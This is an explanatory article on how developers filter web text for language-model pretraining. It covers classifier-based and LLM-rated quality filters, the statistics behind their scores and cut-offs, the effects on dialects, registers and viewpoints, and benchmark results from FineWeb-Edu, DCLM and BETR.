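# Quality Filtering of AI Training Text: Benchmark Gains and the Loss of Dialects, Registers and Viewpoints

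## What quality filtering is and what is disputed about it

Quality filtering is the step in building a language model where developers choose which web pages the model will learn from. They collect far more text than they use, score each page with programs, and discard the pages that score too low. Developers defend the practice because models trained on the filtered text do better on standard tests. Critics object that every quality score depends on somebody's idea of good writing, and that filtering removes text by people who write differently.

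### Pretraining and the web archive behind it

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this narrow skill is useful because almost any task can be written as a text to continue. For example, a model that correctly continues "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is" has translated the sentence. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random settings and works through a corpus that often contains trillions of tokens. After each batch, the training program adjusts the settings so that the model predicts that text a little better. Later stages use much less text to train the model to follow instructions, so most of its exposure to the ways people write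 comes from pretraining.

Few organisations can gather text on that scale. Some large companies run their own crawlers, programs that follow links between web pages and save the pages. Most developers who publish their sources start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a small California nonprofit. Its crawl for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that more than 80 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Baack interviewed the organisation's staff and reports that Common Crawl itself says the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, though people sometimes call it a copy of the internet. Some selection has therefore taken place before any filter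 runs.

Much of the archive is text that nobody would want a model to imitate. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, list boilerplate such as privacy policies, along with program code, pornography and hate speech. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) adds blank documents and machine-generated spam. In Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report on building a large corpus from Common Crawl, Penedo and colleagues mention pages containing only layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up". They suggest that training on such "unnatural" language harms a model because hardly anyone later uses the model on text of that sort. Such training also wastes computation, since a token with nothing to learn from takes as much processing as any other. But a filter that removes too much leaves a corpus too small to train on.

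### Four families of filter

A quality filter is a rule or model that developers use to choose which web pages to keep for pretraining. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every such filter into a function that gives each page a score and a mechanism that keeps or removes the page based on that score, often with a simple cut-off. Developers usually run several filters in a row, so a page has to pass all of them.

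The earliest filters were fixed rules about things a program can count. *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for web text, still applies a set that DeepMind researchers wrote in 2021 for a model called Gopher. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of three to ten characters. It must also contain at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Further rules limit how much of a page may consist of repeated lines or phrases. These rules remove pages such as a list of product codes, which lacks stop words, or one slogan repeated two hundred times. They take little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they do not test what a page is about. They also transfer poorly between languages. *propella-1* (2026) notes that a rule requiring closing punctuation fails for a language that does not mark the end of a sentence, and that a limit on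 word length is meaningless for a language that does not put spaces between words.

Language identification uses a small classifier that examines short runs of letters and names a page's most likely language, with a confidence between 0 and 1. FineWeb kept pages that the classifier marked as English with a confidence of at least 0.65. Errors at this step remove text, just as other filters do. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) note in *FineWeb2* that when the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either dropped or filed under another language. Something similar can happen to people writing in English whose usage differs from the text on which the classifier was built. Albalak and colleagues mention a lower threshold as one way to reduce the harm to minority dialects, though it lets in more pages that are not English.

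In a third approach, developers choose a reference set of texts that they treat as high quality and look for web pages that resemble it. For GPT-3, the reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish these texts from random Common Crawl pages by the words they contain. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held describes the next step as keeping the classifier's mistakes, the crawl pages that it took for reference texts. A variant uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Developers train a small model on Wikipedia alone and drop the pages that it predicts worst.

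In the fourth family, a language model grades the pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the instructions, which award points one at a time. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic. The third point requires a coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, and the criteria for the fourth include "a clear and consistent writing style". Running Llama 3 on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings, used it to score every page, and kept those that scored 3 or more. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a group of English and French models, uses different instructions,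 sorting pages into low, medium and high quality by criteria that include grammar and "audience appropriateness".

Developers set the cut-off that determines how much text a filter keeps. The retention rate is the share of a document pool that the filter keeps, and a lower rate means more aggressive filtering. FineWeb-Edu's filter removed 92 per cent of FineWeb, a retention rate of 8 per cent. Retention rates depend on the starting pool. FineWeb had already passed through language identification and a set of fixed rules, so FineWeb-Edu's share of the original crawl is much smaller than 8 per cent.

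### The same facts on two pages

Two short invented pages with the same information show where filters might part company. The first could come from an encyclopedia:

Blossom-end rot is a disorder of tomatoes in which a dark, sunken patch forms on the underside of the fruit. It results from a lack of calcium in the growing fruit, usually caused by irregular watering. Once watering becomes regular, new fruit is normally healthy.

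The second could come from somebody's blog:

> ok so the bottoms of my tomatoes went black and sunken AGAIN. Aunt Dee says it's blossom end rot, they're not getting enough calcium, and that's on me for forgetting to water and then drowning them. Been doing a little every morning since and the new ones are coming in fine :)

A gardener with a sick plant could learn the cause and the cure from either text. Most fixed rules would treat the two alike, but C4, a corpus that Google released in 2019, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and the blog paragraph ends in a smiley. Language identification should label both as English, perhaps with less confidence for the blog paragraph. A classifier with Wikipedia in its reference set would probably score the encyclopedic page higher, because that set contains many phrases like "is a disorder of" and very few like "ok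 so". A language model that follows the FineWeb-Edu instructions might also score that page higher, since those instructions reward coherence, a clear style and a resemblance to textbooks. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz test real filters with pairs of this kind. They instruct a language model to rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia without adding or losing any facts, and then compare the scores.

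The two tomato pages differ mainly in register, a way of writing tied to a situation or purpose. Diaries, recipes, sermons and news reports are all registers, and the same person may write in several of them. A dialect is a community's variety of a language, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. African American Language (AAL), which some sources call African American English, is the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is at work now. A blog post in AAL differs from Wikipedia in both dialect and register, and a low score alone does not show which difference lowered it.

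Filtering may also affect viewpoint diversity, the range of opinions, experiences and social positions among the writers of a corpus. When a factory closes, the company's press release, the local newspaper's report and a laid-off worker's blog describe it from different positions. A corpus without the blog might contain every fact about the closure but no account from anyone who lost their job.

Gururangan and colleagues also borrow the term "language ideology" from the study of language in society. It means a shared and often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are correct or valuable. One example is the belief that serious writing avoids the word "I". Another is the belief that a double negative shows careless thinking, although double negatives are ordinary grammar in many languages and several dialects of English.

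### Measured results and value judgments

Defenders of filtering judge a filter by the performance of the model trained on the filtered text. They rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on which developers score and compare models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of school and university subjects, while HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene. Hugging Face tested each filter by training two otherwise identical small models, one on text that had passed through the filter and one on text that had not. The final recipe used the filters that raised the average score most. On this account, low-quality text is text that "lowers the performance of the model", whatever a human reader might think of it.

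This position does not require a preference for Wikipedia-like text. Hugging Face warns against equating such text with clean text, and grants that people cannot always recognise high quality by looking at a document, which is a reason to measure it instead. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) makes a related criticism of pipelines that evaluate a corpus only once it is finished, because their filtering criteria are then not tied to the effect on the model. Outsiders can also check the measurements by training the two models again if developers publish their data and code, as Hugging Face did.

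Gururangan and colleagues take the opposing view, that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment". Somebody has to choose the texts that represent quality. Wikipedia editors, professional journalists and Reddit users each represent only part of the population, and a filter that looks for similar text will favour people who write as they do. Baack objects to Reddit votes as a measure of quality on similar grounds. Gururangan and colleagues argue that a different reference set would not solve the problem, because every corpus embodies some language ideology, and which one is appropriate depends on what the corpus is for. They write that some selection is inevitable, and ask developers to document their criteria and give reasons for them. Held, who has worked on the training data for Meta's Llama models, asks students who benefits and who could be harmed when developers call some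 data good and other data bad.

Neither side wants a model trained on menus and spam, and neither claims to have a general definition of quality. They disagree about how much a benchmark score can prove. A higher score shows that the retained text helped a model answer a particular set of questions, which developers choose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says its developers prioritized benchmarks for science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. Losing the tomato blog probably doesn't matter for a model built for those subjects, since the encyclopedia contains the same fact. A model that will answer questions from the general public may benefit more from the blog, because it shows how people describe a sick plant in their own words. Only experiments can show whether a finished model is any worse without such pages.

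## How a filter scores a page and where it cuts

The developers of most leading models use a trained classifier to help choose web text. A classifier of this kind is a program that learns from examples to sort documents into two classes. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Developers choose a reference set and a contrasting sample of ordinary web pages, convert every document into numbers, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then score every page in the pool and keep the highest-scoring pages.

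### From a reference set to a score

The reference set can be small, because a classifier needs far fewer examples than a language model does. Nait Saada and colleagues tried several, from about 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million pages of mathematics. They took their contrast sample from the pool they wanted to filter, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens called RedPajama-V2, and used equal numbers of documents from the two sets. Pages enter the contrast sample because they come from the general web, and nobody checks that they are bad, so the sample mixes spam and broken menus with useful pages such as recipes and local news.

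The classifier needs each document in numerical form, and the simplest method is to count words. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a hash function, which assigns any word to one of a fixed number of slots, and counted the page's words in each slot. This discards word order. A newer method is the embedding, in which a small neural network turns a whole text into a list of numbers (384 in the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues), so that similar texts get similar lists. An embedding can capture that "a dark, sunken patch" and "the bottoms went black" describe much the same thing. It also captures some style, and Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores in their tests mostly track similarity of style or subject.

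Training gives each of these numbers a weight. The weight tends to be positive for words more common in the reference set than in the contrast sample, and negative for words more common on the ordinary web. To score a page, the program multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2.2 gives 0.9.

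Suppose "disorder" has a weight of 0.8 and "ok" a weight of −0.7, and the weights of the other words on each tomato page cancel out. The encyclopedic page then scores 0.69 and the blog post 0.33, although neither word affects whether the advice is correct. Real classifiers combine many thousands of such weights, most of them tiny.

### Why a page can score low for looking ordinary

Nait Saada and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show what these scores measure. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_LQ(x) for the probability of drawing it from the ordinary pool. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality, though the LQ side is just the general web.) Half of the training documents come from each side. The chance that a random training document is x and comes from the reference set is therefore ½ p_HQ(x), and the chance that it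 is x and comes from the web is ½ p_LQ(x). Given that the document is x, the probability that it came from the reference set is

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

A perfect classifier would output this number, and a real one approximates it. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). The likelihood ratio r measures how many times more typical the page is of the reference set than of the web. Since s goes up whenever r goes up, sorting pages by score is the same as sorting them by likelihood ratio. If developers train on samples of unequal size, every r is multiplied by the same constant, which shifts the scores but keeps the pages in the same order.

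So to rank highly, a page has to resemble the reference set and be unlike the ordinary web. In an invented example, the reference set contains both technical explanations and chatty household advice. A page on the anatomy of leaves has a probability of 4 in a billion under the reference set and 1 in a billion under the web, so r is 4 and the score is 0.8. A chatty page on washing wool has a probability of 6 in a billion under the reference set and 12 in a billion under the web, so r is 0.5 and the score is 0.33. The wool page is more typical of the reference set, but even if its content is excellent, it scores much lower because the web is full of pages like it.

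This effect also shows up inside a reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile, a collection of about a million documents on specialist subjects, into ten equal groups by classifier score. They then measured how well language models trained on web pages selected by the same classifier could predict the text in each group. As the selection became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top-scoring group and became sharply worse at predicting the bottom-scoring one, even though both groups came from the set that had served as the standard of quality.

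The researchers think this is mostly good. They argue that the web contains a lot of noise, so a reference text that resembles it is probably one of the weaker ones, and that filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad pages at scale. This argument is convincing for texts that resemble spam, but weaker for texts that resemble diaries or forum replies, because the contrast sample gives the classifier diaries and spam under the same label.

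### GPT-3: encyclopedia, books and popular links

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains in a short appendix how OpenAI selected pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages. OpenAI applied the filter to 45 terabytes of compressed text from crawls made between 2016 and 2019. After filtering, 570 gigabytes (about 400 billion tokens) remained, a little over 1 per cent of the original size.

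The reference texts had a second advantage, since OpenAI also put them directly into the training mix, bypassing the filter, and repeated some of them. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over on average, but on less than half of the filtered web text, so even a blog post that passed the filter might not be used.

OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words from a 2019 crawl from 80 million words each of Wikipedia, a book collection and OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-linked pages. It correctly classified 91.7 per cent of unseen text, so word counts alone are evidently enough to distinguish these sources from the general web. They also found that 1 per cent of the websites in OpenWebText supplied 75 per cent of its documents. The largest contributors included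 the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, so professional news writing made up a large part of this standard of quality.

### DCLM: answers and simple explanations

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a 2024 project in which researchers build rival training sets from a shared pool and compare them by training models with a fixed recipe. The developers filtered the project's own main dataset with fastText, a fast classifier that represents a document by averaging learned vectors for its words and word pairs. Nait Saada and colleagues note that the filter's reference set combines OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, with posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The contrast sample came from web text that had already passed a set of fixed rules. The developers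 kept the top 10 per cent of pages by score.

This reference set defines good text differently from GPT-3's. An informal explanation that would look out of place in an encyclopedia may look normal beside a Reddit answer. The contrast sample is also cleaner. A classifier trained against raw Common Crawl can do well just by separating prose from junk, but once fixed rules have removed most of the junk, it has to separate one kind of prose from another.

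A page can rank high in DCLM with a low score. The preview of *Zyda 2*, a later dataset that includes pages from DCLM, lists fastText scores that appear to come from DCLM's quality filter. One surviving page, a question on an Apple help site about a disk that had suddenly become read-only, scored 0.11. By the formula above, that is a likelihood ratio of about one eighth, so the classifier rated the page as about eight times more typical of the ordinary web than of the reference set. Another surviving page scored 0.05. Both were kept because most other pages scored even lower.

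### FineWeb-Edu: copying a language model's ratings

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face used written criteria instead of examples of good text. Penedo and colleagues print the full instructions given to Llama 3. A page can earn the first point even if it contains advertisements, and the second despite a "disorganized manner and incoherent writing style" if it touches on education. A page that earns the fourth might be "similar to a chapter from a textbook or a tutorial", and one with all five must be "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". Llama 3 also had to write a justification of up to 100 words before giving each total.

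These criteria combine subject, difficulty and style in a single number, so a low rating does not show which of them was the problem. Hugging Face deliberately limited the difficulty by asking about material for primary and middle school, to stop Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. It also tried two Mixtral models from the French company Mistral, and all three models together, but found Llama 3 alone the most reliable.

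The small model that imitates the ratings is an existing embedding model with a linear regression on top, which turns the embedding into a predicted rating. Hugging Face trained the regression on about 410,000 rated pages and rounded its predictions to whole numbers, so a cut-off of 3 keeps a page with a predicted rating of 2.6 and removes one with 2.4. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processing on H100 chips.

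The small model's imitation of Llama 3 reached an F1 score of 82 per cent on pages held back for testing. F1 combines the share of the small model's accepted pages that Llama 3 also accepted with the share of Llama 3's accepted pages that the small model found. If the two shares were equal, Llama 3 would have rejected about 18 of every 100 pages the small model accepted. The test treats Llama 3's ratings as correct, so a high F1 score shows only that the small model reproduces them well. A teacher might still disagree with those ratings.

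With this filter, a page loses points if Llama 3 rates it as uneducational, incoherent or too advanced. The filter uses no contrast sample, so a page does not lose points merely because the web contains many others like it. The likelihood-ratio argument therefore does not apply directly.

This approach is still in use. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, a paper from Google, call it "student-teacher quality filtering" and reuse the FineWeb-Edu instructions but spread the ratings differently. They sort pages into a tree of clusters by similarity and have a large model rate a few pages from each cluster. If nearly all the sampled pages are good, or nearly all are bad, the whole cluster gets that rating. They split mixed clusters into smaller ones and repeat the process. This saves a lot of computation, but it means that most pages are judged by the ratings of their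 neighbours. The filter could discard an excellent page in a cluster of poor ones without the large model ever having processed it.

### Random draws and hard cut-offs

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu use a hard cut, which removes every page below a certain score. GPT-3's filter was partly random. For each page, it drew a random number and kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, which produces mostly small values and an occasional large one. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, along with some that were unlike the reference set.

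To work out the odds, it is necessary to know which Pareto distribution the program used. A textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, and since 1 minus the score is never more than 1, every page would pass. But OpenAI used a function from NumPy, a library for the programming language Python, and the documentation of NumPy explains that this function draws from a shifted version that starts at 0. The chance that a draw exceeds a number t is then (1 + t)⁻⁹. Putting in 1 − s for t gives

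chance of keeping a page = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 0.9 is kept with probability 1.1⁻⁹, or about 42 per cent. The probability falls to about 9 per cent at a score of 0.7, about 2.6 per cent at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. The share of low-scoring pages in the filtered corpus also depends on how common they are in the pool. If 98 of every 100 pages scored 0 and the other two scored 1, the pages scoring 0 would make up about 9 per cent of the filtered corpus, whereas a hard cut at any score above 0 would remove them all.

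OpenAI chose the value 9 to match the scores its classifier gave the Reddit-linked pages. *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte open corpus, uses the same rule with a parameter of 3, which its developers chose because it left them with the amount of web text they needed. A parameter of 3 kept 24 per cent of pages, while 9 would have kept 6 per cent. At 3, a page that scores 0 has a one in eight chance of being kept. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) treats the parameter as a general control for strictness and compares models trained on text filtered at six settings between 1 and 8.

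Developers have also set hard cuts to reach a target corpus size. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open reconstruction of the training data for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. Its developers adjusted the threshold for "high quality" until their Common Crawl portion had as many tokens as Meta had reported. If Meta had used a little less text, a page just above that threshold could have been classed as low quality.

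Other developers have cut by rank or at a fixed score. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves, lists examples of both. CCNet, a pipeline for Common Crawl, ranked pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicted them and cut at one third or two thirds of the ranking. For language identification, the required confidence ranged from 0.50 in CCNet to 0.99 in C4. These projects used different classifiers, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a page that mixes English with another language would have been more likely to be removed by some of them than by others.

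Hugging Face chose a cut-off of 3 for FineWeb-Edu because it gave the best average in tests with small models. Stricter cuts improved scores on questions about knowledge but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense. A cut-off of 2 also worked well, and Hugging Face released that version too. It has 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion at a cut-off of 3, so raising the cut-off by one point on Llama 3's scale removes more than a quarter of FineWeb.

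Even fixed rules involve a comparison between better and worse text. One of FineWeb's rules removes pages where at most 12 per cent of lines end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues chose that threshold by comparing two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which had produced better models, and looking for the range in which the worse version had more pages. They had first tried C4's rule, which deletes every line without closing punctuation. It raised the HellaSwag score more than any other single C4 rule they tested, but it removed about 30 per cent of all tokens, which they decided was too much. Their own rule removes about 10 per cent.

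### How a strict cut enlarges a small difference

Where a filter cuts also affects how evenly it treats different groups of writers. In a hypothetical pool of one million pages, 950,000 come from group A and 50,000 from group B, which could be the speakers of a dialect or people who write recipes. Scores are on an open-ended scale, like the total z above. Within each group they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for group A and −0.3 for group B. This difference is small enough that a random page from B would outscore a random page from A about 42 times out of 100.

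| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Pages kept from A | Pages kept from B | B's share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 475,000 | 19,100 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 95,000 | 2,840 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.43% | 9,500 | 216 | 2.2% |

Group B makes up 5 per cent of the pool before filtering. A lenient cut reduces its share to 3.9 per cent, and the strictest one to 2.2 per cent, less than half the original. Only the cut differs between the three rows; the classifier and the pages are the same. B's share falls because its bell curve thins out faster than A's as scores rise. After adjusting for group size, B has about 96 pages for every 100 in A at a score of 0, 65 at the score that keeps 10 per cent of A, and 48 at the score that keeps 1 per cent. Strict filters select their pages from the top of the range, where this gap is largest.

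Real scores need not follow a bell curve. In DCLM, pages with scores of 0.05 and 0.11 made it into the top tenth, so most of the pool must score close to 0. The example still works if stretching or squeezing the scale could turn both groups' scores into bell curves with the same spread. Such a change keeps the pages in the same order, and a cut by rank depends only on that order.

Unequal spreads are a more serious complication. Suppose that B's mean is still −0.3 but its standard deviation is 1.3, because the group includes both very polished and very rough pages. The same three cuts then leave B with 4.1, 5.6 and 10 per cent of the filtered corpus. Compared with the original pool, B's share is smaller under the most lenient cut but twice as large under the strictest. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the strictest cut would leave B with less than 0.3 per cent. The average difference between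 two groups is therefore not enough to predict how a filter will affect them. Researchers also need to know how many of each group's pages score above the cut that the developers use.

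## How large the benchmark gains are and what they measure

Some of the benchmark gains from strict filtering are large. Most are on questions about school and university subjects, and a corpus that raises one group of scores can lower another.

### The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM results of 2024

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts) on 350 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for the one trained on FineWeb. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and the filter raised the score from 8 points above chance to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. A model reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared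 with about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best open corpus on that test.

Because small models fail many tests completely, Hugging Face used only benchmarks on which models of this size score above chance, improve steadily during training, and get similar results when trained on different random samples of a corpus. This makes the comparison more reliable but leaves out any ability that small models barely have. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

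*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on DCLM, reports that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent but used 6.6 times as much computation. The filter was only one cause of the DCLM model's score. The developers also trained the model on collections of code and mathematics, and it scored about 52 per cent before a final phase in which they lowered the learning rate, filtered the web text more strictly and made mathematics 30 per cent of the training mix.

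DCLM's experiments isolate the filter's effect better because they keep the training recipe fixed. Using models with 1.4 billion parameters, Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting pages from a pool that had already passed a set of fixed rules. They averaged the results over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The pool without further selection gave 27.5. The fastText classifier did best, with 30.2, while asking a language model whether each page would be useful gave 28.6. Three of the seven methods did worse than no further selection.

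Li and colleagues tested whether these gains came from test questions in the training data. They searched their corpus for pages with an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and retrained the model. The scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 per cent on HellaSwag. The gains also held up when the developers trained their 64 per cent model to follow instructions, which lowered its MMLU score by only one point.

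Filtering helps in other languages too. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built filters for 20 languages and ran their main experiments in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. Their models could match the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15 per cent of the training tokens. However, they trained the filters to find pages that resembled a reference set, which included MMLU questions, translated where a translation existed. They did not train the language models on those questions.

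DCLM used test scores to choose its filter. With 7-billion-parameter models and the top 10 per cent of documents kept, a reference set of instruction answers and simple Reddit explanations gave an average score of 41.0. A reference set like GPT-3's gave 37.5, and Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. RefinedWeb, a web corpus with no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so the Wikipedia filter seems to have gained nothing. Keeping the top 20 per cent instead of the top 10 lowered the best result from 41.0 to 38.7.

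Human judgments of page quality were a poor guide to these scores. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to label about 500 pages as good or bad for training a language model, and showed them which tests the model should do well on. The filter that prompts a language model about each page agreed best with their labels. Models trained on the pages it selected scored about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters that agreed less well with the labels scored more than 31.

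### Selecting pages that resemble test questions

Developers who choose filters by test scores could instead select training data that matches the tests directly. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, tried this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They call their method benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR.

BETR starts with 10 million web pages, less than 0.1 per cent of the pool, and more than 14,000 example questions from ten standard benchmarks. Most benchmarks come with separate practice questions, and BETR uses those, leaving the test questions for the final evaluation. It converts every page, and every question together with its answer, into an embedding. For each question, it then ranks all 10 million pages from most to least similar.

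A page's score depends only on its best rank. If r_ij is the rank of page j for question i, the score is

S_j = max_i v(r_ij)

where v is a function that gives better ranks a higher value. Suppose that a page about rusting nails comes 40th for a question on chemical changes and several millionth for every other question. The 40th place determines its score, and the poor ranks do not count against it. To reach the top tenth, a page has to be among roughly the 200 most similar pages for at least one question. The researchers also tried rewarding pages for their average similarity to all the questions, but the resulting model scored 58.2 per cent on the ten tests, compared with 62.2 per cent for the best-rank method.

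Comparing every page in the pool with every question would take too much computation, so the researchers train a fastText classifier to distinguish the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They run it over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring pages, up to 10 per cent of all tokens. Most of these pages are not copies of the questions, since even the top-ranked ones are only moderately similar to them.

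Mizrahi and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering by training more than 500 models of different sizes and calculating compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is how many times as much computation one dataset needs as another to reach the same score. For each dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from the amount of computation. If reaching score *a* takes C₀(*a*) operations with unfiltered text and C₁(*a*) with filtered text, the multiplier is the average of C₀(*a*) / C₁(*a*) over the range of scores.

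BETR's multiplier over unfiltered text was 4.7, so a training run that costs $10 million with unfiltered text would cost about $2.1 million with text selected by BETR. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that DCLM's filter produces, had a multiplier of 2.6. BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline and another strongly filtered corpus ranged from 1.8 to 2.8. The "unfiltered" text had already passed language identification and fixed rules. The multipliers therefore measure what a classifier adds after developers have removed much of the obvious junk, which makes them more impressive.

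### Where the gains fall

The multiplier varies widely between tests, which an average does not show. For DCLM-Baseline it was 10.2 on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and 1.0 on PIQA, which means no saving. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in a larger experiment, in which Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each.

| Test | What the model has to do | No filter | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, tuned to these ten tests |
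|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in school and university subjects | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 77.8 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 47.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| SciQ | Answer science exam questions | 94.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage from a novel | 74.3 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
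| WinoGrande | Decide which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence | 73.2 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 60.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| PIQA | Pick the better of two ways to do a practical task | 80.7 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| TriviaQA | Answer quiz questions | 43.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions that people typed into a search engine | 25.6 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
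| Average | | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |

DCLM-Baseline raises the ten-test average by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain comes from MMLU, which rises by 8.5 points. All of the net gain comes from the first four tests in the table, which cover science and academic subjects. Scores on the other six fall by an average of 0.2 points.

Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions are flat or slightly lower. A HellaSwag question might describe someone cracking an egg into a pan and offer four versions of what happens next. A PIQA question might offer a choice between shaking the crumbs out of a keyboard and rinsing it under a tap. A TriviaQA question might be who won the first football World Cup, and a WebQuestions one might be what money people use in Japan. (These examples are invented.) The falls are small enough to be chance. When the researchers trained ten models on one dataset, with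 less text, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 1.3 on WebQuestions. DCLM's filter therefore did not improve these abilities or clearly harm them.

The pool contained pages that help with such questions. BETR selected the same amount of text from it and raised HellaSwag by 2.6 points, PIQA by 2.5 and TriviaQA by 4.1. DCLM's classifier presumably ranked many of the useful pages below its cutoff.

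Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the knowledge a test requires is concentrated in particular documents, and less well when a model learns it from general text. That fits the difference between ARC and WinoGrande but does not explain TriviaQA, which is purely factual. A possible reason is that quiz questions cover sport, films and music as well as school subjects, so a filter that favours explanations of academic topics may miss the relevant pages.

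The gain also depends on how much text the models train on. With a tenth as much text, the unfiltered model scored 27.4 per cent on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the DCLM-Baseline model scored 52.8. In the longer runs, the gap shrank from 25 points to 8.5.

### Scores on tests that the filter did not target

Mizrahi and colleagues also used BETR to select pages for one test at a time. In these shorter runs, each model trained on the tenth of the same pool that BETR ranked highest for its test. Selecting for HellaSwag alone raised that score from 56.1 to 61.5 per cent, but the model got only 28.7 per cent on MMLU. Selecting for MMLU alone gave 53.0 per cent on MMLU, but HellaSwag fell to 50.8 and PIQA fell from 78.2 to 74.1. Whether a page counts as high quality can therefore depend on the test.

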